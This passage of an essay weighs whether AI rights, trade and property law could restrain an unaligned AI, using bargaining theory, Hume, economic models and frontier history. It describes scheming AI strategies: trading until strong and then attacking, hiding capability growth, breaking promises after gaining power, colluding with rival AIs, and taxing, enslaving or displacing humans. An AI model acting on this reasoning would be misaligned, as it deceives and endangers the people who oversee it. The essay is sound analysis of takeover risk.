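Salib and Goldstein concede that none of this would restrain an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses, or one with nothing to gain from human work. They also concede that rights could make matters worse, since a moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, use its profits to become much stronger, and then attack when humans could no longer win. They think rights would still reduce the danger overall, because without rights war would come almost immediately. Their game starts from that assumption, which may not hold in the real world. If people could safely switch off most AIs of this kind, granting them rights would mean giving up that advantage in return for trade.

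### Why enemies may fight when both would prefer a deal

Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) showed that, because war is destructive, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both sides would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40 percent.

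Such a division exists even when one side is much stronger. If an AI had a 90 percent chance of winning, it could expect 72 percent of the resources from war and humans could expect 8. That still leaves 20 percent to bargain over. Conflicting goals alone therefore don't explain a war. Barnett thinks this should make us more hopeful about AIs whose goals differ from ours.

Patel (1999) summarises Fearon's two explanations for why wars still happen. One is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other does not, and has a reason to bluff. The other is the commitment problem. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over things nobody can divide, such as a holy city, are also commitment problems, though some people treat them as a separate explanation.

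Commitment is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose humans and an AI share resources that yield 100 a year, and a war would permanently reduce this to 80. Humans have an 80 percent chance of winning today, but by next year the AI will have a 90 percent chance. If they fight now, humans can expect 64 a year and the AI 16. The AI offers to give humans 70 a year permanently and keep 30, which would leave both better off than fighting.

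Humans should not believe the offer. From next year the AI could expect 72 a year from war, so it would have no reason to settle for 30. Humans would then get at most 28 a year. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, they would receive at most 352 over ten years, while a war today would bring them 640 on average. So they attack, although both sides would prefer the 70–30 deal if the AI could be held to it. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it was improving.

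Trade could make peace more valuable to the AI than war. If trade added 80 a year, the AI could give humans their 70 and keep 110, which is more than the 72 it could expect from war. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein think that contracts can avoid the danger of shifting power. But the AI may still want better terms. By next year humans could expect only 8 from fighting, so they would have to accept any offer above that, and the AI could demand up to 172. People who foresaw this might still prefer to fight while they were stronger.

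In the interview, Filan also worries that trade itself could shift power. He imagines sending an AI computer chips in return for treating a mole on his back. Before doing the work, the AI uses the chips to get better at war. Salib replies that Filan should be "medium worried", and that AI rights are not "one weird trick that solves AI risk". The duty not to improve without human oversight is partly meant to address this worry. It would slow the shift in power, but only if people could tell when an AI was breaking that duty.

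Byrnes objects that the bargain both sides prefer to war may be extortion. If AIs agreed among themselves to take what humans own, they could demand nearly all of it in return for not starting a war. The terms would get worse as humans grew weaker, until the AIs offered them a painless death if they did not resist. Both sides would still prefer that bargain to war. Barnett doubts this would happen, because he expects AIs to create so much new wealth that people could still retire comfortably. He admits that he has not fully defended this view. Fearon's argument cannot settle the disagreement, since it shows only that some bargain exists, not that its terms would be tolerable for the weaker side.

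### Would a strong AI keep a promise it made when it was weak?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think people should not rely on such promises. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that is indifferent to people but still weak enough for them to shut down. A reckless rival is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both the AI and humanity. The AI asks its makers to let it become a superintelligence first, and promises to spend a large share of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for people. Everyone would gain if it kept its promise.

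Once an AI became a superintelligence, nobody could punish it for breaking an earlier promise, and keeping the promise would mean giving up a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might be able to bind itself. People would still have no way of knowing whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or mistaken about what it would later want. The AI could offer them tools for reading its mind, but they could not tell whether the tools worked.

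They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing, and a salesman wants $8,000 for a car he says works. Buying it makes sense only if you think the chance that it works is above 80 percent. Now suppose most salesmen are cleverer than you, can see that you know nothing about cars, and bring out the broken ones. You would be wise to buy nothing, so an honest salesman with a good car loses a sale too. Being desperate for a car or hearing more promises doesn't help.

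An AI's good record would not help much either. If half of all AIs would keep their promises even when strong, and the other half only while weak, both kinds would behave perfectly at first. After a thousand kept promises, the chance that a given AI is trustworthy would still be 50 percent. Hume's knave creates a similar difficulty, but he remains within reach of the law, and people who keep dealing with him may eventually catch him. They would have no such chance to catch an AI that breaks its word only once it is in control.

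Yudkowsky and Soares also do not expect an AI to feel bound by a promise. They argue that the benefits of a good reputation lie in the distant future, so natural selection could more easily give people a general dislike of cheating than make them keep their word only when their reputation was at stake. They think training is unlikely to give an AI the same dislike. Psychopathic people seem to have less of it than others and often keep bargains anyway, but they cannot become powerful enough to ignore the people they owe.

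The two do think that sufficiently intelligent agents could trust each other. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the two work, wrote simple programs that could read each other's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code is quite different. Two superintelligences might make deals this way, but people can't make such deals with an AI because they can't read its mind well enough to predict what it will do, let alone what a much more intelligent successor will do.

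Yudkowsky and Soares think weaker AIs, by contrast, may well keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. They doubt that the habit would last once an AI became superintelligent, just as most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at the age of four.

### Deals that need less trust

This objection is strongest against a single huge promise that comes due after the AI has taken control. Ordinary trade can avoid such promises. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends favouring deals that both sides can complete soon and whose completion they can verify. If an AI designs a vaccine, for example, people can test it before they pay, so they don't have to rely on the AI's honesty.

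Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* applies this thinking to AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. Developers could pay such an AI to reveal its true goals or help stop more dangerous AIs later. It might accept because its developers will probably replace it before it becomes strong enough to rebel.

If the AI does its part first, it has to trust people to do theirs. Redwood Research suggests offering the AI better terms to make up for its doubts. If an AI gives up something it values at 100 and thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep their side of the deal, it should ask for at least 200 in return.

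How large an offer an AI would need also depends on how much it wants. An AI that values every additional paperclip equally would need a very large one, because a 10 percent chance of taking over the universe is worth a tenth of the universe to it. Another AI might get 90 percent of everything it could want from 1 percent of the universe's resources. A reliable promise of that 1 percent would be better for it than any takeover attempt with less than a 90 percent chance of success. According to a comment on *Making deals with early schemers*, AIs of this second kind would cooperate in return for very little, and it would be a great waste not to make them credible offers.

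Small deals let people trade with an AI without having to predict what it will become. If people pay for one vaccine at a time, a dishonest AI can cheat them out of one vaccine at most. But small deals cannot rule out a later betrayal, because the AI can still save its earnings and attack when it is ready.

Someone outside the deal can also enforce it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) starts from the observation that contracts and courts make it safe for people to cooperate with strangers whose intentions they don't know. Under its proposal, an AI agent must supply a mathematical proof that its next action complies with the contract, and the action goes ahead only if the proof passes a check. The check doesn't require knowing the agent's intentions. The agent doesn't have to prove its whole plan in advance, so it can change course as it learns more. However, the method can protect people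 only against harms that the contract describes, and only while the AI cannot act without passing the check.

Courts can enforce a deal only if they know what the two sides agreed. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) studies AI agents that negotiate written contracts with each other, some in ordinary language and some in formal notation, so that an outside authority can see the terms and step in when an agent breaks them. For deals between AIs and developers, some writers have suggested a foundation that would hold money for an AI, with trustees who had a duty to serve the AI's interests. The AI would then not have to rely on the goodwill of the company that could delete it.

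The AI would still have to believe that the foundation existed. *Being honest with AIs*, also from Redwood Research, points out that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives. A developer could show it forged bank statements or a fake contract, so it has good reason to be suspicious. The paper proposes that developers be honest with AIs, so that an AI has some reason to believe them when they make an important promise.

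Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people should keep their word to AIs, even though they do not expect a superintelligence to do the same. In mid-2024, ChatGPT sometimes gave more thorough answers if a user promised it $2,000, and some people promised this without intending to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such promises wrong whether or not ChatGPT can feel anything.

A developer that always paid what it promised would build a record that later AIs could learn about in training. The record would be more convincing if outsiders kept it, because the developer also chooses the training data. An AI that found the record convincing could be willing to do its part of a deal first, which is useful when people can check the work. But the developer's record would not be evidence about whether the AI would keep its own promises once it no longer needed people.

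## What happens once the AI is stronger than its partners?

A psychopathic person is one human among billions. A few police officers can arrest him, and he can't defeat everyone who would come to their aid. A superintelligence might be able to defeat everyone who opposed it, and sanctions would then no longer restrain it, just as the penalty for a failed raid on the steel mill stops mattering once the raid is certain to succeed.

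Hume considers this situation in section III of the *Enquiry*, the same book that describes the sensible knave. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we treated them. He thinks "the laws of humanity" would oblige us to be gentle with them, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. They would immediately have to hand over anything we wanted, and only our "compassion and kindness" would restrain us.

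Hume thought people keep the rules of justice because everyone gains from them. When one side is far stronger, in his view, it gains nothing by keeping them, and only its compassion protects the weaker side. If a superintelligence were the stronger side and we were the weaker, we would lose that protection too, because an unaligned AI has no compassion.

Hume thinks people plainly stand in this relation to animals. He adds that their great superiority over American Indians tempted Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and led them to abandon all restraints of justice and even of humanity. But the Indians could resist, and for a long time did so effectively, so their history shows how a stronger party behaves as its advantage grows.

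### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

When settlers and a tribe claimed the same land, they could fight over it or bargain. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) explained the choice by comparing what each side would lose by fighting with what it would lose by bargaining. According to *Raiding and Trading in the American West* in The American Conservative, their theory is that fighting is more likely when one side has better weapons, and bargaining is more likely when land rights are clear.

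According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, the United States signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles with them in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties.

In the early years, war was expensive for those who wanted the land. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that it would be cheaper and more just to send troops against settlers who intruded on Indian land than to fight the war they might provoke. Settlers usually had to do their own fighting or rely on local militias. After the country built up a standing army, first for the Mexican War of the 1840s and again around the Civil War, soldiers did the fighting and taxpayers paid for it.

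The Mises Institute's *The Standing Army* reports that Anderson and McChesney, after accounting for population change and newly settled land, found that the first build-up added almost 12 battles a year and the second about 25. The Mises Institute campaigns against standing armies. Other conditions were also changing at the time. The frontier was reaching the Great Plains, where many tribes followed the bison and land ownership was less clear, which made bargaining harder just as fighting became less of a burden for the settlers.

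A treaty could also be an unfair trade. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) used a computer to compare the language of about 600 agreements from 1784 to 1911 and ranked them by the harshness of their terms. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger, although treaties still far outnumbered battles. In 1871 the president lost the right to negotiate treaties with tribes, but this change made little difference. Spirling concludes that institutions do little for the weaker party when the other side's power is overwhelming.

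The United States had paid about $800 million for Indian lands by the twentieth century, according to *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. But *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) found that the government used its military strength to push the prices down. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a "buyer's market" after 1812, in which Indians rarely had any choice but to sell and officials often obtained their consent by fraud or duress.

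Some treaties were hardly trades. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed away the nation's land in the Southeast, against the wishes of its government. The army later marched the Cherokee west, and thousands died. In a count of treaties and battles, this is a treaty. An AI that was becoming stronger than people might likewise keep signing contracts with them, each worse for them than the last, and look like a peaceful trading partner until quite late.

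Most of the Americans involved presumably had a conscience. We could expect an AI without one to treat a weaker partner better than they did only if the AI had more to lose.

### Thompson's four situations

The hopeful answer is that even an unbeatable AI would have something to lose. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an unaligned AI that needs zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then removes the owners' protections from the scenario one by one.

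At first, people can still punish the AI. If it steals zinc, they can take the zinc back, fine the AI, or limit its electricity and computing power. The AI would rather steal than buy, but it would rather buy than be punished. In the model, people punish a theft only if ignoring it would cost them more. If a theft does $10 million of damage and punishing it costs $50 million, they don't punish it, and an AI that foresees this will steal. Real people may punish even at a loss. Most of the students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment paid to punish free riders although they gained nothing by it.

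Thompson next assumes that no government can punish the AI but that equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas. People can move part of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The economist Charles Tiebout described in 1956 how towns compete for residents who can move away, and Thompson applies the same logic to robbers. The AI does best if it "skims", taking some of the zinc every year but leaving enough that people stay.

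In the third situation people can't flee, because there is only one AI or because one is far stronger than the rest. Thompson relies here on the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 argument about bandits and dictators. A bandit who passes through a village once takes all he can carry. A bandit who settles there to rob it every year does better to take only a share, because villagers who expect to lose the whole harvest have no reason to plant. He has what Olson called an "encompassing interest" in what they produce. Thompson's AI taxes people for the same reason.

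Finally, if the AI gets only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have access to the same zinc and none has secure control of it, it has no reason to leave people any for next year. But people can decide how much to produce before it arrives, and it can steal only zinc that has already been mined. If they produce only what they need themselves, a raid is hardly worth the effort. An AI that wants more zinc has to pay in advance and come back for it later.

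This last idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule. Armed traders could have robbed the inland communities that supplied ivory, rubber and wax, but these producers kept little in stock, so the traders often gave them goods on credit and collected the ivory afterwards. In Thompson's version, the AI must be patient enough to wait for delivery. If the zinc is worth 20 to the AI on arrival, and it could gain 10 immediately by ignoring people and doing something else, it pays in advance only if it values a gain on delivery at least half as much as the same gain now.

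### How patient the AI must be

Whether a monopolist AI taxes or steals depends on three yields. (The letters are Thompson's and don't have the meanings they had in the prisoner's dilemma.)

- S is what the AI gets in the first year if it steals everything.
- T is what it gets every year if it taxes.
- s is what it gets in each later year after stealing, when people have less to take and less reason to produce.

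With a discount factor of δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by taxing instead of stealing. The left side is the drop in its yield after a theft, discounted by one year. Suppose stealing yields 100, taxing 30, and each later year after a theft 5. Then δ must be at least 70/95, or about 0.74. The table shows how this minimum changes with s.

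| Yearly yield after a theft (s) | Value of taxing at δ = 0.9 | Value of stealing at δ = 0.9 | δ needed for the AI to tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 145 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 300 | 280 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 300 | 325 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 300 | 460 | none is enough |

In the last row, stealing leaves the AI better off in the first year and in every later year, so it steals however patient it is. Thompson excludes this case by assuming that T is larger than s. That assumption is reasonable if zinc comes from miners who work less once they have lost everything, but less so if the AI can run the mines with its own machines.

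The same inequality applies when people can flee to a rival AI, except that s is then what the first AI can take from what they leave behind. If people can move nearly all their production, s is small and the AI only has to be moderately patient. If they own mostly mines and farmland, they can't take much with them, so s is larger.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He doubts that the third condition is likely, because an AI that expects to last indefinitely should be patient. But an AI's discount factor also depends on what it can do with resources today. Suppose it can use zinc to build machines that double its wealth every year. A tonne of zinc next year is then worth only half a tonne now, so δ is 0.5. With the numbers in the first row of the table, this AI would steal even if it expected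 to last indefinitely, unless the taxes it could collect were also growing very fast.

### Taxation, servitude and fair trade

Thompson's AI never trades in the second and third situations. Paying for zinc costs more than taking it, so once nobody can punish the AI, it only decides how much to take. If it holds back enough for people to survive, it rules them rather than trading with them.

The restraint may also leave people with very little. Suppose they would produce 100 units of zinc a year untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most at a rate of 50 percent. People then produce 50 units and keep 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the AI. The AI has no reason to lower the rate, because it would collect less.

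Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people. He argues that an owner who profits from his slaves' work has a reason to provide food, health care and education, and that self-interest would keep him from gratuitous cruelty. But self-interest protects people only as far as treating them well raises output. Slave-owners in the Americas also profited from their slaves' work, and they whipped people to get more of it. A purely selfish owner would also have no reason to feed someone too old or ill to work again, unless neglecting them made the others work less.

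A ruler who gains from his subjects' work won't necessarily protect them. Joseph Stalin expected to rule the Soviet Union for many years and needed large harvests, yet his government seized so much grain that millions of people starved in 1932 and 1933. A superintelligence might judge its interests better, but it might also care more about controlling people than about what they produce.

Thompson suggests that the AI could gain by limiting its own power, as some rulers have done. If people trusted it to keep to a fixed tax rate, they would invest more, and it would have more to tax. But kings who accepted limits often faced nobles or parliaments that could resist them if they broke their word. Nobody could force an unbeatable AI to keep its promise, so it would have to make people believe it anyway.

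In Thompson's model, people receive their highest payoff when the AI pays in advance, the same as in ordinary trade, and only lose under the monopolist, although he presents each situation as worse for people than the one before. They lose under the monopolist because the model gives them no choices there. They can't agree to stop producing a surplus until the AI pays for it. If they could, they might get better terms. And if the AI in the final situation could force people to mine zinc, it wouldn't need to pay them. What people get therefore depends largely on whether they can refuse to work, and a superintelligence that wanted their labour would have strong reason to stop them from refusing.

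### When rival AIs work together

Competition among AIs protects people only if the AIs don't collude. Thompson acknowledges that they might, and describes people in that case as subjects of a monopolist. Byrnes thinks collusion is a serious danger. In his debate with Barnett, he argued that a broad coalition of selfish agents might agree to replace the existing rules with new ones that benefit all its members.

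The patience that makes an AI tax instead of steal also helps it collude. Suppose two AIs each rule half of humanity. While they compete for people, each collects 30 a year. If they agree to raise taxes, each collects 45. One of them could break the agreement by charging only 40, attract everybody, and collect 80 for a year, but competition would then return it to 30. It would gain 35 once and lose 15 in every later year, which isn't worth it if its discount factor is 0.7 or more. An AI patient enough to meet Thompson's threshold of 0.74 would therefore keep to the agreement.

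More rivals make collusion harder. If ten AIs each ruled a tenth of humanity, one that broke the agreement could collect 400 in the first year, and only AIs with a discount factor of about 0.96 or more would keep to it. Collusion would also be harder if the AIs could secretly offer people better terms. But copies of the same model might trust each other without any threat of punishment, and AIs that could read each other's code could check whether the others intended to keep the agreement.

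Hume thought alliances of the strong could break down for another reason. He writes that men everywhere have been strong enough to keep women in slavery if they stood together, but that women can usually "break the confederacy" through social skill and charm. His argument assumes that individual men want something that women give more readily to those who treat them well. If some AIs wanted people's willing help, they might have a similar reason to abandon an alliance against people.

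### When the AI wants land or energy

Thompson's tax collector spares people because it wants what they produce. On the American frontier, settlers mainly wanted the land, which was just as useful to them after its owners had left. In the model's terms, s was higher than T.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, gives Filan an example of the choice between taking people's land and taxing them. As he tells it, the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, but an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to let the Chinese keep working and tax them instead. On this account, the Mongols spared the Chinese because taxing them was worth more than using their land as pasture, and the same reasoning would have favored killing them if the pasture had been worth more.

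An AI might similarly compare a wheat field with a field of solar panels. If the panels would bring it more than it could collect from the farmer, it would take the field, and the more it valued future gains, the more reason it would have to do so. It might leave people alone if it could get enough energy elsewhere, such as in deserts or in space, using fewer resources than it would need to displace them.

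An AI that wanted nothing people owned could still harm them by accident. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop. Suppose heat from its factories costs people 50 a year, and preventing the damage would cost the AI 10. Any payment between 10 and 50 would leave both sides better off. But the deal requires the AI to want something people can give, which is doubtful if it can supply itself with everything. Paying would also give the AI a reason to threaten more heat to get paid more, and people who couldn't resist would have to go on paying.

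### Would AIs protect human property to protect their own?

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs might respect human property even if they had no use for human work, because AIs that owned property would want to preserve the legal system that protects it. Salib and Goldstein's proposal relies on trade, but under Assadi's, people could live on income from land and company shares while AIs did all the work.

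He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska, which he values at about a trillion dollars. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and Alaska could not defeat them in a war. But people in every other state would worry that they might be next, and would have less reason to work or invest. He also points to Russia after 1917, when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. (A civil war was going on at the same time, so confiscation can't take all the blame.)

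Assadi expects the future economy to contain AIs of many levels of ability. If the most capable ones robbed people, the weaker ones would see that they could be next. They might refuse to work for the same wages, or destroy their own computers before anyone could seize them. Even an AI that was itself safe from robbery might lose more from this resistance than it gained by taking human property. Barnett similarly suggests that AIs might spare less capable agents because they expect newer AIs to overtake them. Byrnes's doubts about norms among selfish agents apply to this argument too.

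Filan objects that the AIs could agree to rob only those who do no useful work. A weaker AI that still had a job would then have no reason to worry about what happened to people. Assadi answers that every AI may become obsolete one day and would want to keep its savings when it did, so a rule that let the strong rob the useless would threaten all of them.

But people already face a version of this choice, and few respond as Assadi would expect. Filan notes that many people who worry about AIs much more capable than humans still eat pigs, although they could set a good example by sparing weaker creatures. Assadi replies that people who kill pigs aren't breaking any rule against killing that pigs themselves follow, and that most people have never considered the question. AIs would know from the start that more capable AIs might follow them.

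The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They had farms and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. He argues that driving them out was irrational because it gave tribes further west good reason to fight to the death instead of trusting the United States. Perhaps it was, but white Americans' own property seems to have remained quite secure. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1840, two years after the army marched the Cherokee west, that nowhere was the love of property keener than in the United States.

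White Americans could rob the Cherokee without fearing that they would be next, because they knew they would never be Cherokee. An AI can be equally sure that it will never be human. Assadi's argument works only if AIs see the seizure of human property as a threat to anyone who becomes obsolete, rather than as a rule that applies only to humans. They might be more likely to see it that way if they and humans had long owned shares in the same companies and used the same courts. He notes that the British settlers and the Tasmanians had no shared system of property when they met, and he regards theirs as the closest case to total dispossession.

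Filan also worries that one violation could set off others. If 200 AIs each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of robbing people, the chance that at least one did so would be about 63 percent. The rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but thinks the other AIs might stop the first offender to protect the system. He believes the United States should likewise have stopped settlers from invading Cherokee land.

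Assadi puts the risk of human extinction, slavery or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. His main worry is a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that rapidly outgrows the rest of the world economy. It could produce everything it needed by itself, so a general strike wouldn't hurt it and it would have no reason to care whether anyone else's property was safe.

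## What if the AI gains little from having humans as partners?

A psychopathic person needs other people even if he cares about none of them. He can't grow all his own food, make his own medicine or fill his own teeth, so he would lose almost everything if nobody dealt with him. An AI that could run its own mines, factories and power stations would lose far less. The argument from psychopathic people depends on cooperation being beneficial, and such an AI might gain very little from it.

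### Trading with a partner who is worse at everything

The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more efficiently. The gains come from comparative advantage, which a country has in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than the other country does.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 machine parts or carry out 50 safety checks, while a person can make one part or carry out one check. The AI is far better at both, but it gives up two parts for every check it does, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades 1.5 parts for each check the person does, it saves half a part per check, and the person gets half a part more than he could have made himself.

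So there may be something worth buying from the person however good the AI becomes. But the person has to live somewhere and eat. Suppose the AI could use the land and energy that keep him alive to make 20 parts an hour.

| What the AI does | Its gain (parts per hour) |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
| Buys a check from him every hour | 0.5 |
| Makes him carry out the check for nothing | 2 |
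| Takes his land and energy | 20 |

The AI gains more from trading than from not trading, but it gains most from seizing the land. Even forced labour is worth only a tenth as much to the AI as the land, so Thompson's monopolist, which spares people in order to tax them, would have no reason to spare this person.

Ricardo compared trade with self-sufficiency and assumed that each side could refuse a deal and keep what it had. He didn't claim to rule out theft. Whether a stronger side would do better by robbing the weaker one depends on the consequences of robbery. People may fight back or wreck the land, other AIs may become alarmed, and the robber loses all later trade, which Salib and Goldstein expect to be valuable.

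In the example, the AI gains 19.5 parts an hour more by seizing the land than by trading. If it lost 10,000 parts taking the land, it would recover them in about three weeks. If it also had to use 20 parts an hour on guards and repairs, the land would be worthless to it. Ongoing losses therefore protect the person much better than a single large loss, at least against a patient AI.

### The sunlight that falls on Earth

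Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues against people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a layer of collectors that captures all its light. If the AI left a gap for Earth, it would lose about one part in 2.2 billion of that light. Bernard Arnault had a fortune of $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because the loss would be small, just as Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford to.

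Yudkowsky compares trading with the AI for sunlight to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. Even if the cookie were worth more than $77 to Arnault, he would buy it from someone who charged less. To get their sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than what it could make with the same light, and Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could. He accepts Ricardo's arithmetic and gives an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hotdogs and buns. But he points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour remains available, whatever resources it takes to keep the workers alive.

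His argument also assumes that the AI would want all the sunlight. An AI that was content with a few gigawatts would not need ours. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI went off to the woods with one solar panel would consider that AI a failure and build another. He also expects that an AI's goals would have many parts, and that a little more energy would always help slightly with at least one of them. The AI's desire for that extra energy might be very weak, but it would be enough if the AI gave up nothing by taking the light.

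If the AI had to fight for the light, whether a war was worthwhile would depend heavily on its patience. An AI with a discount factor of 0.95 a year would value Earth's share of the light forever at 0.3 seconds of the Sun's whole output, so almost no war would be worth fighting for it. An AI that valued each of the next billion years equally would put the same share at about five and a half months of the Sun's output, which might justify quite a large war. But the AI might not need to fight, since it could take the light just by finishing the shell.

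An AI that cared about people even slightly could save them with little energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, would be enough for everyone. But an AI that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even that much.

Horses show what can happen to workers who cost more to keep than their work is worth. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and about 4.5 million in 1959. Horses could still pull carts after trucks arrived, and by Ricardo's reasoning there was presumably still useful work for them. But their owners had to buy hay, and many decided that the work no longer justified the cost of feeding them.

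The number of horses has since risen to between six and seven million, largely because people like riding. In their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) note that total spending on horses has never approached zero. People keep most of the remaining horses because of human tastes, which an AI might not share.

People differ from horses in other ways. Horses never traded with anyone, since their owners decided what they did and ate. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that horses, unlike people, could not use new technology to become more productive. Horses also did not own the engines that replaced them, whereas people own AIs and can spend the profits on each other's work. But that ownership protects people only as long as the AI respects it.

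### "We don't trade with ants"

A common reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) argues in *We don't trade with ants* that this reply misunderstands why we don't. Ants could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks, keep other insects off crops and look for smoke inside walls. We can't get most of this by force, because attacking ants would get us only their dirt and a few crumbs.

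Ants would also be cheap. A colony of a million eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, so Grace guesses that $5 a day would be enough to hire it. She estimates from how fast meat ants strip a carcass that they could remove about 70 grams of crumbs a day, which she thinks is more than falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. Human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour, and sweeping floors is one of the jobs where ants have the least advantage.

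Grace thinks the obstacle is communication. People have no way to explain to ants which jobs they want done or what they would pay, and ants may not be able to remember a bargain for five minutes. If we could make them understand that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house and be killed for staying, both sides would gain. An AI can talk to people, so it would not face this barrier.

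Her estimates are rough, but good enough to support her point that a much weaker creature can still be useful. However, she concedes that ants can do many things people can't, while AIs will probably be able to do everything people can eventually. We would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. She adds that AIs may become very powerful before they can do all this, so people might keep some niche jobs for a while.

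Ants would be good trading partners because their work is worth more than their food. The person who carries out checks is a poor trading partner because he uses land worth 20 parts an hour to do work worth 2. Being able to talk helps him explain what he can offer, but doesn't make it more valuable.

### What human work is worth when machines can do all of it

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) finds in *We Won't be Missed* that if machines could do every job, wages would approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. For example, nobody would pay an accountant more than it would cost to have a computer do the accounts.

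Restrepo notes that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. In the example, the price of a check would then be two parts. The person would do better than at 1.5 parts, but the AI would no longer save anything by hiring him. Even if people earned good wages in such an economy, the AI might not care whether they worked.

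As computing power grew, workers' share of all income would fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10<sup>54</sup>. Eight billion brains would then provide less than one part in 10<sup>26</sup> of the total. He writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in that future nobody would miss us. Refusing to work would then give people no bargaining power.

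A tiny share of a huge economy could still be a good income. Restrepo argues that average wages would be higher than before the machines arrived. Suppose a few workers moved to a zone without AI, where they produced as much as before and earned their old wages. In an efficient economy, moving them could not raise total output, so they must add at least as much outside the zone, and competing employers there would pay them at least their old wages.

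The argument works only if no resources besides computing power and human skill are scarce. If land or energy is scarce, the people in the zone have to compete with AIs for it. Restrepo accepts this, but thinks the harm would be limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident than Restrepo that workers would gain. (Neil Thompson did not write the model of the AI that wants zinc.) In their response, *Discussion*, they warn that the owners of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the full value of what they produced. An AI that held such power itself could underpay people in the same way.

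Trammell (2025) argues in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* that economic theory alone doesn't settle whether wages would fall, let alone fall too low to live on. People often ask why anyone would hire them if a robot could do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. Trammell answers that a kilowatt-hour might then be expensive, because it could produce a lot of valuable things.

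The example of parts and checks works the same way. If the AI learned to make 1,000 parts an hour but could still do only 50 checks, it would give up 20 parts for each check it did, and the person could earn up to 20 parts an hour by checking, instead of 2. If it learned to do 1,000 checks an hour but still made 100 parts, it would give up only a tenth of a part for each check, and the person would do better to make parts, at one an hour. But an AI that became ten times better at making parts could probably also make ten times as many on the person's land, so a higher wage would not make the person safer.

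According to Trammell, wages reliably fall if machines can replace workers perfectly and the economy is short of something it can't make more of, such as land. They can also fall if investors move money from tools that help workers to robots that replace them. Trammell doesn't say how likely either is.

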